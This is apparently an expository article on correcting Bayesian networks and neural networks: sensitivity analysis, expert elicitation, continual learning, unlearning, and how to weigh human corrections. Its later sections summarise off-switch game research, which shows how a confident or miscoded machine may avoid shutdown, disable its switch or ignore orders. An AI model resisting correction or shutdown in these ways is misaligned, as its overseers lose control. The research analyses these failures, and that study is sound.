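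In one test, there was smoke in the building but no report of people leaving. The network gave fire a probability of 25%, but Chan and Darwiche thought it should be at least 50%. SamIam found five ways to repair the network.

| Entry | Old value | Value needed | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 1% | 3% | 1.1 |
| Smoke without fire | 1% | 0.3% | 1.2 |
| Tampering | 2% | 80% | 5.3 |
| Report when nobody has left | 1% | 77.6% | 5.8 |
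| People leave without an alarm | 0.1% | 92.3% | 9.4 |

Chan and Darwiche rejected the last three as absurd. The last column uses log-odds because they proved that changing one entry for a true-or-false variable can't move the log-odds of any conclusion by more than it moves the log-odds of the entry. Raising the probability of fire from 25% to 50% changes its log-odds by 1.1, so no single-entry edit smaller than that could have worked.

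The same bound limits side effects. In another test, an editor raised the prior for tampering from 2% to 3.6%, a change of 0.616 in log-odds. Before the change, the network gave fire a probability of 2.9% in this test. The bound limited the new value to between 1.6% and 5.3%, and recalculating gave 2.1%. An editor can therefore check how much a change could alter other probabilities before running the network on other cases.

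Small changes to very low or very high entries can have large effects. For example, when people had reported an evacuation but there was no smoke, lowering the rate of false reports from 1% to 0.47% raised the probability of tampering from 50% to 65%. Conclusions already close to 0% or 100% move much less in percentage points.

Some repairs require changing several entries together. In *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (Chan and Darwiche, 2012), changing any single entry in the alarm's table could not lower the probability of tampering from 2.87% to 1%, but changing several could. The paper shows how to find the combination of changes that disturbs the network's other conclusions least. Chan and Darwiche warn that repairing one conclusion may spoil another that the expert had accepted.

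### Two repairs for the disease test

Suppose an expert says that a positive result should mean a 30% chance of disease instead of 9.2%. If t is the false-positive rate, the network's probability of disease after a positive result is 0.009/(0.009 + 0.99t), which equals 30% when t is about 2.1%. Changing the prior to about 4.1% instead would also give 30%. Raising the detection rate alone can't, because even a test that finds every case gives only 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0891), or about 10%.

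| | Disease after a positive result | Change in log-odds of the entry | Share of all tests that are positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 9.2% | None | 9.8% |
| False positives lowered to 2.1% | 30% | 1.52 | 3.0% |
| Prior raised to 4.1% | 30% | 1.45 | 12.3% |
| Detection raised to 100% | 10% | No finite value | 9.9% |

The two successful repairs are almost the same size in log-odds, so size is a poor basis for choosing between them. But they predict very different overall rates of positive tests. Among 1,000 people tested, one predicts about 30 positive results and the other about 123, and chance would usually shift these figures by only about 5 and 10, respectively. A clinic could therefore choose between the repairs using its existing records, without finding out which patients were ill.

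The records can't show that the expert is right. If 9.8% of tests are positive, the records fit the original network, but they also fit a network with a prior of 3.3% and a false-positive rate of 7.1%, and that network gives the expert's 30%. To test the 30% directly, someone would have to follow up patients with positive results and see how many have the disease.

The expert's estimate and the network may also apply to different populations. A specialist mostly sees patients whose symptoms have already worried another doctor, and perhaps 4.1% of those patients have the disease, compared with 1% of the public. If so, the prior for the public should stay at 1%, and the editor should add a variable for symptoms or referral. Sensitivity analysis can find changes to the existing tables that would produce the expert's answer, but it can't suggest a new variable, and choosing the right edit takes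 knowledge from outside the network.

### How well do experts supply probabilities?

Many networks need more probabilities than an expert can comfortably give. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2013) describes a network for oesophageal cancer built with two oncologists. The part describing the tumour had 40 variables and needed about 1,000 probabilities. Neither patient records nor published studies could supply them, and the team spent over a year trying standard methods of questioning without success. The doctors found mathematical notation difficult and could not picture 100 patients with the same rare combination of features.

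The team then described each case in words and put a scale beside it, marked with percentages and phrases such as "improbable". The doctors now gave 150 to 200 probabilities an hour, and the work took two months. They could also edit whole rows by stating a trend, for example that patients with ulcerating tumours were 10% worse off than patients with another type. The software then moved 10% of the probability at each depth of invasion to the next depth.

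Expressing probabilities only in words would have caused errors. In the team's earlier studies, people used "improbable" to mean about 15%, but the oncologists used it for 5% or less because they avoid the word "impossible" with patients. In *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks*, Druzdzel and van der Gaag (2013) propose accepting whatever an expert is willing to state, including comparisons such as "A is more likely than B". Their method treats these statements as constraints and derives a distribution over each probability, which shows how precisely the expert's statements determine it.

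The oncologists never wanted to give values very close to 0 or 100%, and they rounded most of their answers to the nearest 5%. Chan and Darwiche's results suggest this could matter a great deal. In the disease example, recording the prior as 5% instead of 1% would raise the probability of disease after a positive test from 9.2% to 34%. Van der Gaag and colleagues planned to use sensitivity analysis to find the most influential entries and ask the oncologists about those again.

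The researchers tested the first version on 155 patients. The cancer stage to which it assigned the highest probability matched the recorded stage, one of six, in 61% of cases. They called this encouraging for rough estimates, and the records contained errors. Because the test evaluated the tables and arrows together, it can't show how accurate the individual probabilities were.

Nafar and colleagues used language models as the expert. They took 80 published networks, removed the probabilities and had models such as GPT-4o estimate each row of the probability tables from a description of the variables. Most of the models' estimates were closer to the published tables than equal probabilities for every value were. GPT-4o's estimates helped most when they were used as pseudo-counts with only 3 to 30 samples. With 10,000 samples, the data alone did best.

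The researchers also used networks to classify cases in nine real data sets. With 10 training cases and arrows learned from data, adding the language model's estimates raised the average score from 0.63 to 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the full training data, the average gain was not statistically significant. Scores fell on some data sets, including Puffin, where the score with 10 cases dropped from 0.97 to 0.91. The language models date from 2024 and early 2025. Because the networks were public, some of the answers may have been in the models' training data.

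### Do edits improve networks learned from data?

*Bayesian Networks for Clinical Decision Support in Lung Cancer Care* compares arrows drawn by clinicians with arrows learned from 117,426 patient records. All the networks used 13 variables and estimated their probabilities from the data in the same way, so only the arrows differed. The networks predicted whether patients would survive for one year, and the table gives their AUC, the measure used earlier for the pneumonia models.

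| Source of the arrows | AUC |
|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.749 |
| Learned from data, six algorithms | 0.793 to 0.810 |
| Learned, with clinicians' ordering of events | 0.806 |
| Learned, with clinicians' views on pairs of variables | 0.805 |

Limited guidance from the clinicians made the learned networks look more like the clinicians' own and hardly changed the learned networks' accuracy. The researchers chose the version that used the order of events to prevent arrows from running backwards in time. An editor can therefore sometimes remove implausible arrows with almost no loss of predictive accuracy.

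Some of the learned networks' advantage may come from record-keeping, so the clinicians' low score does not show that they misunderstood lung cancer. About a third of the data was missing, and the researchers found that a simple model could predict survival with an AUC of 0.72 just from which fields were blank. They therefore treated "missing" as a value of each variable. The clinicians had drawn arrows for causes of death and had no reason to draw one for an empty field. As with the asthma curve, a high AUC on patients who received the usual care does not show that the arrows are right about causes, which they must be to guide the choice of treatment.

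In *The value of PROMs for predicting erectile dysfunction in prostate cancer patients*, Osong, Hasannejadasl and colleagues (2024) edited in the other direction, starting from arrows drawn by physicians and using learned networks and published research to add, remove and reverse some of them. The final network had an AUC of 0.94 on the 505 patients used to fit its tables and 0.84 on 216 patients from other hospitals, where its probabilities were also poorly calibrated. Six variables had arrows pointing to the outcome, so the outcome's table would have 64 rows even if each variable had only two values, and many rows probably relied on very few patients. The study was designed to compare patients' questionnaires with clinical records, and its scores do not isolate the effect of the edits.

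Experts sometimes suggest no changes, as in *A Bayesian network and heuristic approach for systematic characterization of radiotherapy receipt*, where physicians reviewed a network learned from 8,217 cases. The network may have been sound, but their approval would be stronger evidence of this if they had also found a few false arrows added to a copy.

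## When can new data correct a model automatically?

An algorithm can update a probability table without an expert by adding each new case to the table's pseudo-counts as it arrives. This corrects a mistake only if the model already gives some probability to the right answer and the algorithm follows Bayes' rule closely enough. A small table can meet both conditions. A neural network with millions of weights can only approximate Bayes' rule, and the approximation introduces new errors.

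### Updating in steps

Suppose data arrive in two batches, D₁ and D₂. After the first batch the model holds the posterior p(h | D₁), which then serves as the prior for the second:

p(h | D₁, D₂) = p(h | D₁) × p(D₂ | h) / p(D₂ | D₁)

Since p(h | D₁) is proportional to p(h) × p(D₁ | h), using it as the prior for D₂ gives a result proportional to p(h) × p(D₁ | h) × p(D₂ | h). Training on both batches at once, or in the opposite order, gives the same result. For example, suppose a model starts with counts of (1, 1). One batch contains three successes and one failure, and the other contains two successes and four failures. The model ends with counts of (6, 6) whichever batch comes first.

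The algorithm can therefore delete the first batch after using it, provided that once h is known, D₁ does not help further to predict D₂ (Kessler, Cobb and colleagues, 2023, *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*). A second copy of the same test result fails this condition, as did the two Chernobyl reports that shared a source.

### What it means not to forget

*Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines forgetting by how a learner's predictions change when it trains on data generated from those predictions, rather than by accuracy. These data contain nothing new, so on average the predictions should stay the same. If they shift, the update has lost information.

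A model with counts of 9 successes and 1 failure passes this test. It predicts success with probability 90%. An imaginary success would raise the prediction to 10/11 and an imaginary failure would lower it to 9/11, and the average is still 0.9 × 10/11 + 0.1 × 9/11 = 0.9. The probability of two successes in a row also stays at 81.8% on average. A learner that stores only a success rate and moves it halfway towards each outcome fails the test, which means it forgets. Its prediction goes from 90% to 95% after a success or 45% after a failure, which still averages 90%, but its probability of two successes in a row rises from 81% to 83% on average.

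Sanati and colleagues proved that exact Bayesian updating never forgets in this sense, over any number of imaginary steps. The proof depends on a cancellation. The learner generates imaginary data D with probability p(D), and Bayes' rule then divides by the same p(D):

Σ p(D) × [p(h) × p(D | h) / p(D)] = p(h) × Σ p(D | h) = p(h)

The sums run over all possible data, so the average posterior equals the prior. The theorem has five assumptions:

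- The probability of the data is well defined.
- The learner follows Bayes' rule exactly.
- Its predictions average over the hypotheses, weighted by the posterior.
- The future it simulates depends on its current state and not on earlier ones.
- The integrals allow a change in the order of integration.

None of these requires any hypothesis to be true, so the theorem also covers misspecified models. It guarantees that the learner keeps information, but the learner's predictions can still be wrong, since even a learner that ignores all data never forgets.

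Large models rarely follow Bayes' rule exactly, because computing p(D) would require summing over every possible setting of the weights. Variational inference finds the closest distribution in a simple family, such as a separate bell curve for each weight. A Laplace approximation finds the most probable weights and fits a bell curve that matches the curvature there. Neither method stores the exact posterior, so the cancellation no longer holds.

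Sanati and colleagues demonstrated this by fitting a straight line to the same four points in different orders. Exact updating gave the same final predictions each time, but a variational learner with separate bell curves did not. Neither did gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. They conclude that approximate methods forget. However, breaking an assumption removes only the guarantee, so a particular approximation might still pass the test on a particular problem. In their experiments with small networks, training was fastest with an intermediate amount of forgetting.

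### A rate that changes

Keeping all the old information is a problem when the old data no longer apply. Suppose a model assumes that a machine has a fixed success rate, starts with counts of (1, 1) and sees 200 successes in 1,000 trials. Its counts are then (201, 801) and it predicts 20.1%. An engineer replaces a part, and 80 of the next 100 trials succeed. The counts become (281, 821), so the estimate rises only to 281/1,102, or 25.5%. If the machine kept succeeding 80% of the time, the estimate would reach 50% about 1,000 trials after the repair and 75% after about 11,000.

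The algorithm has followed Bayes' rule exactly, but the model is misspecified because it assumes a fixed rate. Under that assumption, the order of the trials makes no difference, so the model treats the last 100 as though they were scattered among the first 1,000. The standard deviation of the rate is 1.3 percentage points both before and after the 100 trials, so the model's explicit uncertainty does not reveal the problem.

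The warning sign is a very low p(D), the probability that the model gave to the new data. The model expected about 20 successes, give or take 4, and the actual number was 14 standard deviations higher. Bayes' rule uses p(D) only to rescale the posterior, so someone has to check it separately.

One remedy is to discount the old counts before adding the new ones. Keeping 5% of (201, 801) leaves (10.05, 40.05), and adding the new trials gives 90.05/150.1, or 60%. If the machine has not changed, however, discounting loses useful evidence. The last column of the table shows this case, with only 20 successes in the 100 new trials. The estimate stays near 20% but becomes less certain as the model discards more of the old counts.

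| Old counts kept | Estimate after 80 successes in 100 | Standard deviation after 20 successes in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25.5% | 1.2 points |
| 20% | 40.0% | 2.3 points |
| 5% | 60.0% | 3.3 points |
| None, restarting from (1, 1) | 79.4% | 4.0 points |

The model cannot calculate the 5%. An engineer who knows about the new part could set it manually, or could add the missing hypothesis that the rate changed just before the last 100 trials and could now be anything from 0 to 1. Under that hypothesis, every number of successes from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so 80 successes have a probability of 1/101. Under a fixed rate, the probability is about 10⁻³³. Even if the prior probability of a change is one in a million, the posterior probability is practically 100%, and the estimated success rate is about 79%. If 20 of the 100 trials had succeeded, the same model would have kept nearly all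 the weight of its old counts. A fuller version would allow for a change before any trial.

Kessler and colleagues give a similar example, in which exact inference estimates the mean of a stream of numbers. The first 110 numbers were centred on −1 and the next 110 on 1. The estimate ended near 0, which was wrong for both groups. Discounting would be the wrong repair because the researchers wanted the model to do well on both groups, which requires two means and a way to tell which one applies. The machine example would also need two estimates if the last 100 trials came from a second machine while the first was still in use. The 1,100 results would look the same either way, so choosing the right repair requires knowing where they came from.

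### Hypotheses with zero probability

A model with a fixed rate effectively assigns a prior of zero to every hypothesis in which the rate changes. Zero times any likelihood is zero, so no amount of data can raise the probability of such a hypothesis. Data can overcome a prior that is tiny but not zero. If each trial's result is four times as probable under a new hypothesis as under the old one, ten trials multiply the odds by 4¹⁰, or about a million. A hypothesis that started at one in a million would then have a probability of about 50%.

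Zero probabilities can enter a model by accident. If an algorithm fills a table from raw counts, without pseudo-counts, any combination that has not yet occurred gets a zero, and the network rules out every explanation that depends on it. Deleting a hypothesis because it seems absurd has the same effect. The oncologists who disliked giving values close to 0 or 100% were avoiding this problem. Once a hypothesis is at zero, someone has to give it a positive probability by hand before data can affect it.

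### Protecting the weights of a neural network

A neural network's parameters are its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies the signals passing between its units. Ordinary training adjusts all of them to fit the current data, so training on a second task can overwrite what the network learned from the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and continual learning is the attempt to train on a sequence of tasks without it. The survey *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (Adel, 2025) gives the usual measure of forgetting, backward transfer, which is a network's final accuracy on an earlier task minus its accuracy just after learning that task, averaged over all the earlier tasks. A fall from 95% to 70% on one task counts as −25 points. Backward transfer is a version of the fourth test of a correction, which is whether the correction survives later updates.

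A Bayesian neural network stores a distribution for each weight, usually as a mean and a standard deviation. The data determine some weights precisely and barely constrain others, so an update can keep the well-determined weights nearly unchanged and mostly change the rest.

Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, does this with a penalty. Mishra, Kucharský and Bürkner (2026), in *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, still use it. For one earlier task, training minimises

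new loss + (λ/2) × Σ Fⱼ × (θⱼ − θⱼ*)²

Here θⱼ is the current value of weight j, θⱼ* is its value after the earlier task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fⱼ is the average squared slope of the earlier task's loss with respect to that weight, so it is large when a small change to the weight would have mattered. Suppose λ is 1, a weight's old value is 0, and the new loss is ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at 1. The sum of the new loss and the penalty is lowest at 1/(1 + F). A weight with an F of 99 therefore moves 1% of the way from 0 to 1, and one with an F of 1 moves halfway. F plays the same role as the old pseudo-counts.

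Variational continual learning, from 2018, uses the old posterior as the new prior more directly. After each task it stores an approximate posterior, q_old, and on the next task it looks for the distribution q that minimises

KL(q ‖ q_old) − average log-likelihood of the new data under q

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much q differs from q_old and is zero when they are identical.

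Kessler and colleagues tested this method on handwritten digits, split into five tasks of two digits each. With a single output layer for all the tasks, its accuracy on earlier tasks was barely better than that of ordinary training. To test whether the approximation caused this, they trained a network with ten hidden units on five simple tasks in sequence, sampling its posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method whose samples approach the true posterior. The network reached 100% accuracy when trained on all five tasks at once, so suitable weights existed, but it still forgot earlier tasks when trained in sequence.

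The weak point was the step that turned the samples into a formula for the next prior. The formula removed probability from weights that the next task needed, which is nearly the same problem as giving them zero prior probability. The experiment does not contradict the theorem, because the stored posterior was still approximate.

The researchers' own method, ProtoCL, did better by applying Bayes' rule to far fewer numbers. It uses an ordinary network to turn each image into a short list of numbers, and it keeps a distribution over the average list for each class. These distributions can be updated exactly. In tests that required choosing among all ten digits, ProtoCL averaged 93.7% accuracy, compared with 33.0% for variational continual learning. A version of the older method that stored old examples, as ProtoCL does, scored 53.0%, so storage alone doesn't explain the gap. On a harder set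 of 100 image classes, ProtoCL reached only 24.0%.

Adel explains why choosing among all the classes is so difficult. A network might learn to tell 1 from 2, and later 7 from 8. Unless it is told which pair an image belongs to, it must also tell 1 from 7, two digits it was never trained on together.

### Networks that remember too much

Protecting old weights can also leave a network unable to learn. Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks*, present a method called MESU that forgets on purpose. It changes the mean of each weight by

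−σ² × (slope of the new loss) + σ² × (prior mean − current mean) / (N × prior variance)

In the first term, the weight's variance σ² sets the step size, so uncertain weights move further. The second term pulls the weight back towards its original prior. N is the number of recent batches that should influence the weights. If N is infinite, every past batch keeps its influence, and σ² shrinks towards zero as data accumulate until the weights hardly move. A finite N keeps σ² above zero.

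Bonnet and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden units on 200 tasks in a row, each with the pixels of the digit images shuffled differently. A Bayesian method without forgetting became so rigid that its accuracy on new tasks stuck at about 70%. MESU, which discards old evidence, averaged 91.4% on the recent tasks it was meant to remember. A version of elastic weight consolidation averaged 88.5% on those tasks and, unlike MESU, needed a signal whenever a new task began. But MESU discards old evidence even when nothing has changed, so it also loses knowledge that is still correct.

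Repeated data caused a similar problem. The method without forgetting treated every pass through the same digits as new evidence. After 1,000 passes, it had become so confident in its weights that its uncertainty no longer distinguished familiar images from unfamiliar ones, while MESU's still did.

Approximate updates also pass their errors on to later updates. *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (2026) examines how an error in the prior mean affects the next posterior when the prior is a bell curve. For a single parameter, a small error is multiplied by the ratio of the posterior variance to the prior variance. About a tenth of the error remains if new data cut the variance to a tenth, but nearly all of it remains if the prior is so narrow that the data barely reduce its variance. An editor can use the same calculation to estimate how quickly data would correct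 a wrong value entered by hand.

### Corrections to an approximate posterior

Khan (2025), in *Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction*, gives a formula for what approximate updates leave out. An approximate posterior in effect replaces the loss on each past example with a simpler surrogate, such as a straight line or a parabola, based on the current weights. When new data move the weights, the surrogates may no longer fit. To match full retraining within the same family of distributions, an update has to minimise

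average new loss + KL(q ‖ q_old) + Σ average of (true lossᵢ − surrogateᵢ)

Each average is over weights drawn from q, and the sum covers every past example and the original prior. Dropping the sum gives variational continual learning. The sum is the correction, and Khan treats it as a precise measure of how much new learning interferes with old.

Suppose a model estimates a quantity from a prior guess of 0, which counts as one observation, and an actual observation of 2. Its estimate is 1. An observation of 4 should then move the estimate to 2, the average of 0, 2 and 4. But if the model can only store bell curves of a fixed width, it can't record that the estimate of 1 rests on two values, so it gives 1 and 4 equal weight and gets 2.5. The correction for the earlier observation brings the estimate back to 2. A model that can also narrow its bell curve gets 2 without the correction.

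An algorithm can therefore reduce the error by storing a more detailed posterior or by keeping old examples and recalculating their losses. For a network with a million weights, a bell-curve posterior that included every correlation between weights would need about 500 billion numbers, so keeping examples often takes less storage. Mishra and colleagues tried both a small store of old data and elastic weight consolidation on networks that estimate posteriors. Across three case studies, their methods reduced forgetting compared with plain sequential training.

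Khan shows that existing methods for continual learning, for merging separately trained models and for estimating the effect of removing an example are special cases of this formula. He says it should also cover model editing. He argues that more accurate posteriors need smaller corrections and so allow faster adaptation. But the target is always the result of full retraining. Even after retraining on all 1,100 trials, the model with the fixed rate would still predict 25.5%.

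### Removing data

Sometimes the right correction is to remove data, which researchers call unlearning. With an exact posterior, an algorithm can divide out the likelihood of the unwanted data x:

p(h | D without x) ∝ p(h | D) / p(x | h)

For pseudo-counts, this is subtraction. If the eight failures that undid the engineer's earlier correction came from a broken sensor, subtracting them takes the counts from (9, 9) back to (9, 1), as long as someone recorded which trials used the sensor. Division can't restore a hypothesis that x had ruled out, because its posterior and likelihood are both zero and 0/0 is undefined. The algorithm would have to recompute the posterior from the original prior and the remaining data.

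With an approximate posterior, an algorithm can remove the surrogate for x, but the surrogates for all the other examples depend on weights that x helped to determine, so Khan's formula also includes a correction for each of them. In the earlier example, the values 0, 2 and 4 have an average of 2, and removing the 4 should give 1. TracIn, a method that leaves out the corrections, takes a full step along the slope of the removed example's loss and gets 2 + (2 − 4) = 0. An influence function, an older method, divides that step by the curvature of the remaining losses, which is 2 here, and gets 1. This is exact because the losses are parabolas. In a neural network the curvature changes as the weights move, so some error usually remains.

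MESU also forgets by dividing out the likelihood of an old batch. The batch is no longer available, so Bonnet and colleagues assume that all the batches in memory contributed equally and remove a 1/N share of their combined effect. This discounts old evidence gradually, but it can't remove the effect of one patient's records or one sensor's readings.

### Updating without reading

None of these methods requires anyone to understand the weights. Rochussen and Fortuin (2026), in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, observe that people find it extremely hard to choose sensible priors for weights because the weights have no clear meaning. Their method instead learns the priors from a collection of related data sets. When making predictions, it can update its approximate posterior in small batches and reach exactly the same result as from all the data at once, even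 though the priors have no meaning that a person could check.

Suppose one of the millions of weights in a neural network has a mean of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.02. An algorithm can use these numbers to decide how far to move the weight, but a person can't tell from them what the weight does or whether 0.31 is a mistake. The weight's position in the network doesn't help either, because swapping two hidden units along with all their connections leaves every prediction unchanged. A false-positive rate in a Bayesian network can also have a mean, such as 9%, and a standard deviation, but a doctor knows what the rate refers to and can judge whether 9% is plausible.

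A person can still use the uncertainty in a network's output. Bonnet and colleagues trained a network on photographs of five families of animals, then showed it whales, which belonged to none of them. The network's epistemic uncertainty separated the whales from the familiar animals, while the scores of an ordinary network did not. Someone who noticed this could collect and label pictures of whales, but the algorithm would have to work out which weights to change.

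## Should a human correction override the model or count as evidence?

Someone who finds a mistake often has no new data and can only say that a particular conclusion is wrong. An algorithm can override the model by setting the value to what the person says, as happened when physicians redrew risk curves. Or it can treat the statement as evidence and update the model with Bayes' rule, giving the statement more weight the more reliable the person is.

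### Weighing a statement

For a yes-or-no claim, Bayes' rule is simplest with odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × P(statement | claim true) / P(statement | claim false)

Suppose a model assigns a claim a probability of 99%, or odds of 99 to 1. A person who is right 90% of the time says the claim is false. They would say this 10% of the time if the claim were true and 90% of the time if it were false, so their statement divides the odds by 9, to 11 to 1. The probability is still about 92%. A second, equally reliable person who independently says the same lowers it to 55%, and a third lowers it to 12%.

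These figures assume that the people's errors are unrelated. If all three are repeating one report, and the report is right 90% of the time, the second and third statements add no evidence. The table also includes a case with a 50% chance that all three are repeating one report and a 50% chance that their errors are unrelated.

| People who say the claim is false | Independent | 50% chance of a shared source | Shared source |
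|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 2 | 55% | 86% | 92% |
| 3 | 12% | 86% | 92% |

In the middle column, a third person barely changes the model's confidence, and ten people would leave it at 89%, slightly higher than three would. If the claim were false, ten independent people would all say so only about 35% of the time, compared with 90% for ten people repeating one report, so their agreement suggests that they share a source. A model that wrongly assumed independence would fall to 12% after three statements when it should have stayed at 92%.

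A single accuracy figure can also mislead, because the formula depends on two rates: how often the person objects to true claims and how often they object to false ones. If a careful reviewer objects to 90% of false claims but only 1% of true ones, one objection divides the odds that a claim is true by 90, which lowers the model's confidence from 99% to 52%.

### What each treatment gets wrong

An override passes on human mistakes. If the model's 99% is well calibrated, the claim is still true in 11 out of 12 cases after one objection, and an override would get all 11 wrong. *How sure is sure?*, a University of Cambridge article about people who are unsure of their own labels, says many systems are nevertheless designed as if the people who correct them were always certain and right.

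Treating a correction as evidence gives the wrong probability when the model is overconfident. Suppose that only 60% of the claims the model holds at 99% are true, and that the person correcting it is right 90% of the time. If the person objects to one of these claims, its probability should fall to 14%, but the model reports 92%. Overriding the model would be right 86% of the time. With a person of this accuracy, overriding is better than keeping the claim whenever fewer than 90% of such claims are true. Someone with records of past cases can check how many were true.

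A confidently wrong model can also learn to treat the people who correct it as unreliable. Suppose it assigns a 50% probability to a new reviewer being reliable, meaning right 90% of the time, and 50% to the reviewer guessing. The reviewer then objects to a claim that the model considers 99% likely. Under the model's probabilities, a guesser would object 50% of the time and a reliable reviewer only 10.8% of the time. The probability that the reviewer is reliable therefore falls to 18%, while the probability of the claim falls only to 98%. After objections to three such claims, the probability that the reviewer is reliable is 1%, and a fourth objection has almost no effect, even if all four are correct.

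### Obedient robots and robots that infer

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two ways of treating human orders in a mathematical model of a person and a robot. The value of each action is a weighted sum of its features. The person knows the weights but sometimes orders the wrong action. One robot follows every order, while another uses the orders as evidence to estimate the weights and takes the action that looks best under that estimate.

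If the second robot has the right model and averages over the full posterior, it does at least as well on average as the obedient robot, and better if the person ever makes mistakes. As it learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best.

Missing features can reverse this result. In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, robots whose models lacked some of the features disobeyed too often, and some performed worse than an obedient robot would have. For example, a robot might control a heater with low, medium and high settings but have a model that can represent only "warmer is better" or "cooler is better". No weights in that model make medium the best setting, so the robot will not follow an order for it. Irrelevant extra features made robots in those simulations more obedient, and the robots still eventually reached the best possible performance.

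### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine that works for a person would let that person switch it off. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow the action or switch it off. The action is worth U to the person, and switching the machine off is worth 0. The machine aims to maximise the value to the person, but it has only a probability distribution over U.

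A person who never makes mistakes allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). Not waiting is worth max(average of U, 0). Waiting is therefore never worse, and it is better whenever U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the action is worth 10 if it is good and −20 if it is bad. The table compares acting at once, waiting for a perfect judge, and waiting for a person who decides wrongly 10% of the time.

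| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a person with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |

With the fallible person, waiting stops being worthwhile once the machine is about 95% sure that the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general formula for a bell-curve belief about U, with mean μ and variance σ²:

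incentive to wait = σ² × r − |μ| × c

Here r is the average rate at which the person's probability of allowing the action increases with U, and c is the probability that the person reverses what the machine would have done alone. The first term is the benefit of the person's judgement, and the second is the expected loss if the switch were triggered at random. When σ² is close to zero, only the second term remains.

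Sometimes a machine should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, because the car's task is clear and the passenger's judgement is poor. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any belief about U and any pattern of human error, and shows that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that when the person's rationality is limited, the machine must be uncertain for it to keep its off switch.

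### Why the incentive can fail

As a machine learns what people want, its uncertainty shrinks, and so does its reason to accept correction. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. It does little harm if the machine has learned the right goal, but people most need the off switch when the machine has confidently learned a wrong one. In the off-switch game, the person's decision is also the only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a machine with other sources might disable its switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself. Designers can't fix this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because too much uncertainty makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

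A programming error can remove a machine's incentive to defer to a person, even when the machine is uncertain. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows which value applies. In 10% of games, a sign error makes the machine calculate the −50 as +54. It then takes the risky action whatever the person says, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. The machine therefore loses 50 in 5% of games, or 2.5 on average, which is more than it can gain from all the other games. An off switch that the machine can ignore does not help, because no instruction changes the faulty calculation.

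*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) also shows that if the machine has information the person lacks, the best joint strategy sometimes has it avoid shutdown, even when the person is perfectly rational. Letting the two communicate a limited amount can make the machine defer less. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine of this type will shut down whenever an attentive person would ask it to, but only under conditions that are hard to guarantee. For example, the person must never request a needless shutdown, and the machine must know everything the person has observed.

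### Corrections that no hypothesis explains

Robots that learn from physical corrections face the same problem of a missing hypothesis. Suppose someone turns a robot's hand to keep a coffee cup upright, but the robot's model includes only the cup's distance from the table. The push also changes the cup's height slightly, so a robot that treats every push as evidence about height will learn something false. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, developed a way to detect such cases. They assume that

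P(what the person does | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β × cost under θ)

where θ is the set of weights on the robot's features and β measures how closely the person's behaviour fits those weights. Earlier methods fixed β in advance, whereas this one keeps a joint distribution over θ and β. At β = 0, every θ predicts the same random behaviour, so the data leave the distribution over θ unchanged. Behaviour that fits no θ therefore makes low values of β more probable and barely changes the robot's estimate of the goal.

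The researchers asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The model's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, the method inferred the correct weights and a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the model could not represent, the method found no set of weights clearly more likely than the others and put most of the probability on the lowest β. But from a different starting position, some routes that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the method confidently inferred the wrong goal. Combining all 12 demonstrations reduced that confidence.

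Calculating the joint distribution takes too long while someone is pushing the arm, so for corrections the robot estimates β from effort. It compares the push with the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. A push straight down is an efficient way to lower a cup, so a wish to lower it explains the push well. A mostly sideways push that also lowers the cup gets a low β. The robot then updates its weights:

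new weights = old weights − α × q × (features after the push − features before it)

Here α sets the step size, and q is the probability that the robot's features explain the push. Earlier methods in effect set q to 1. The researchers told 12 more people which feature to correct, then used their pushes to learn how q depends on β.

A study with 12 participants then compared the new method with a fixed β, and each participant used both methods on four tasks. In two tasks the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot's model included the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Regret measures how far the robot's final behaviour was from the desired behaviour.

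| | Relevant feature in the model | Relevant feature missing |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) |
| Total movement of the weights | No significant difference (p = 0.16) | Smaller with estimated β (p = 0.0025) |

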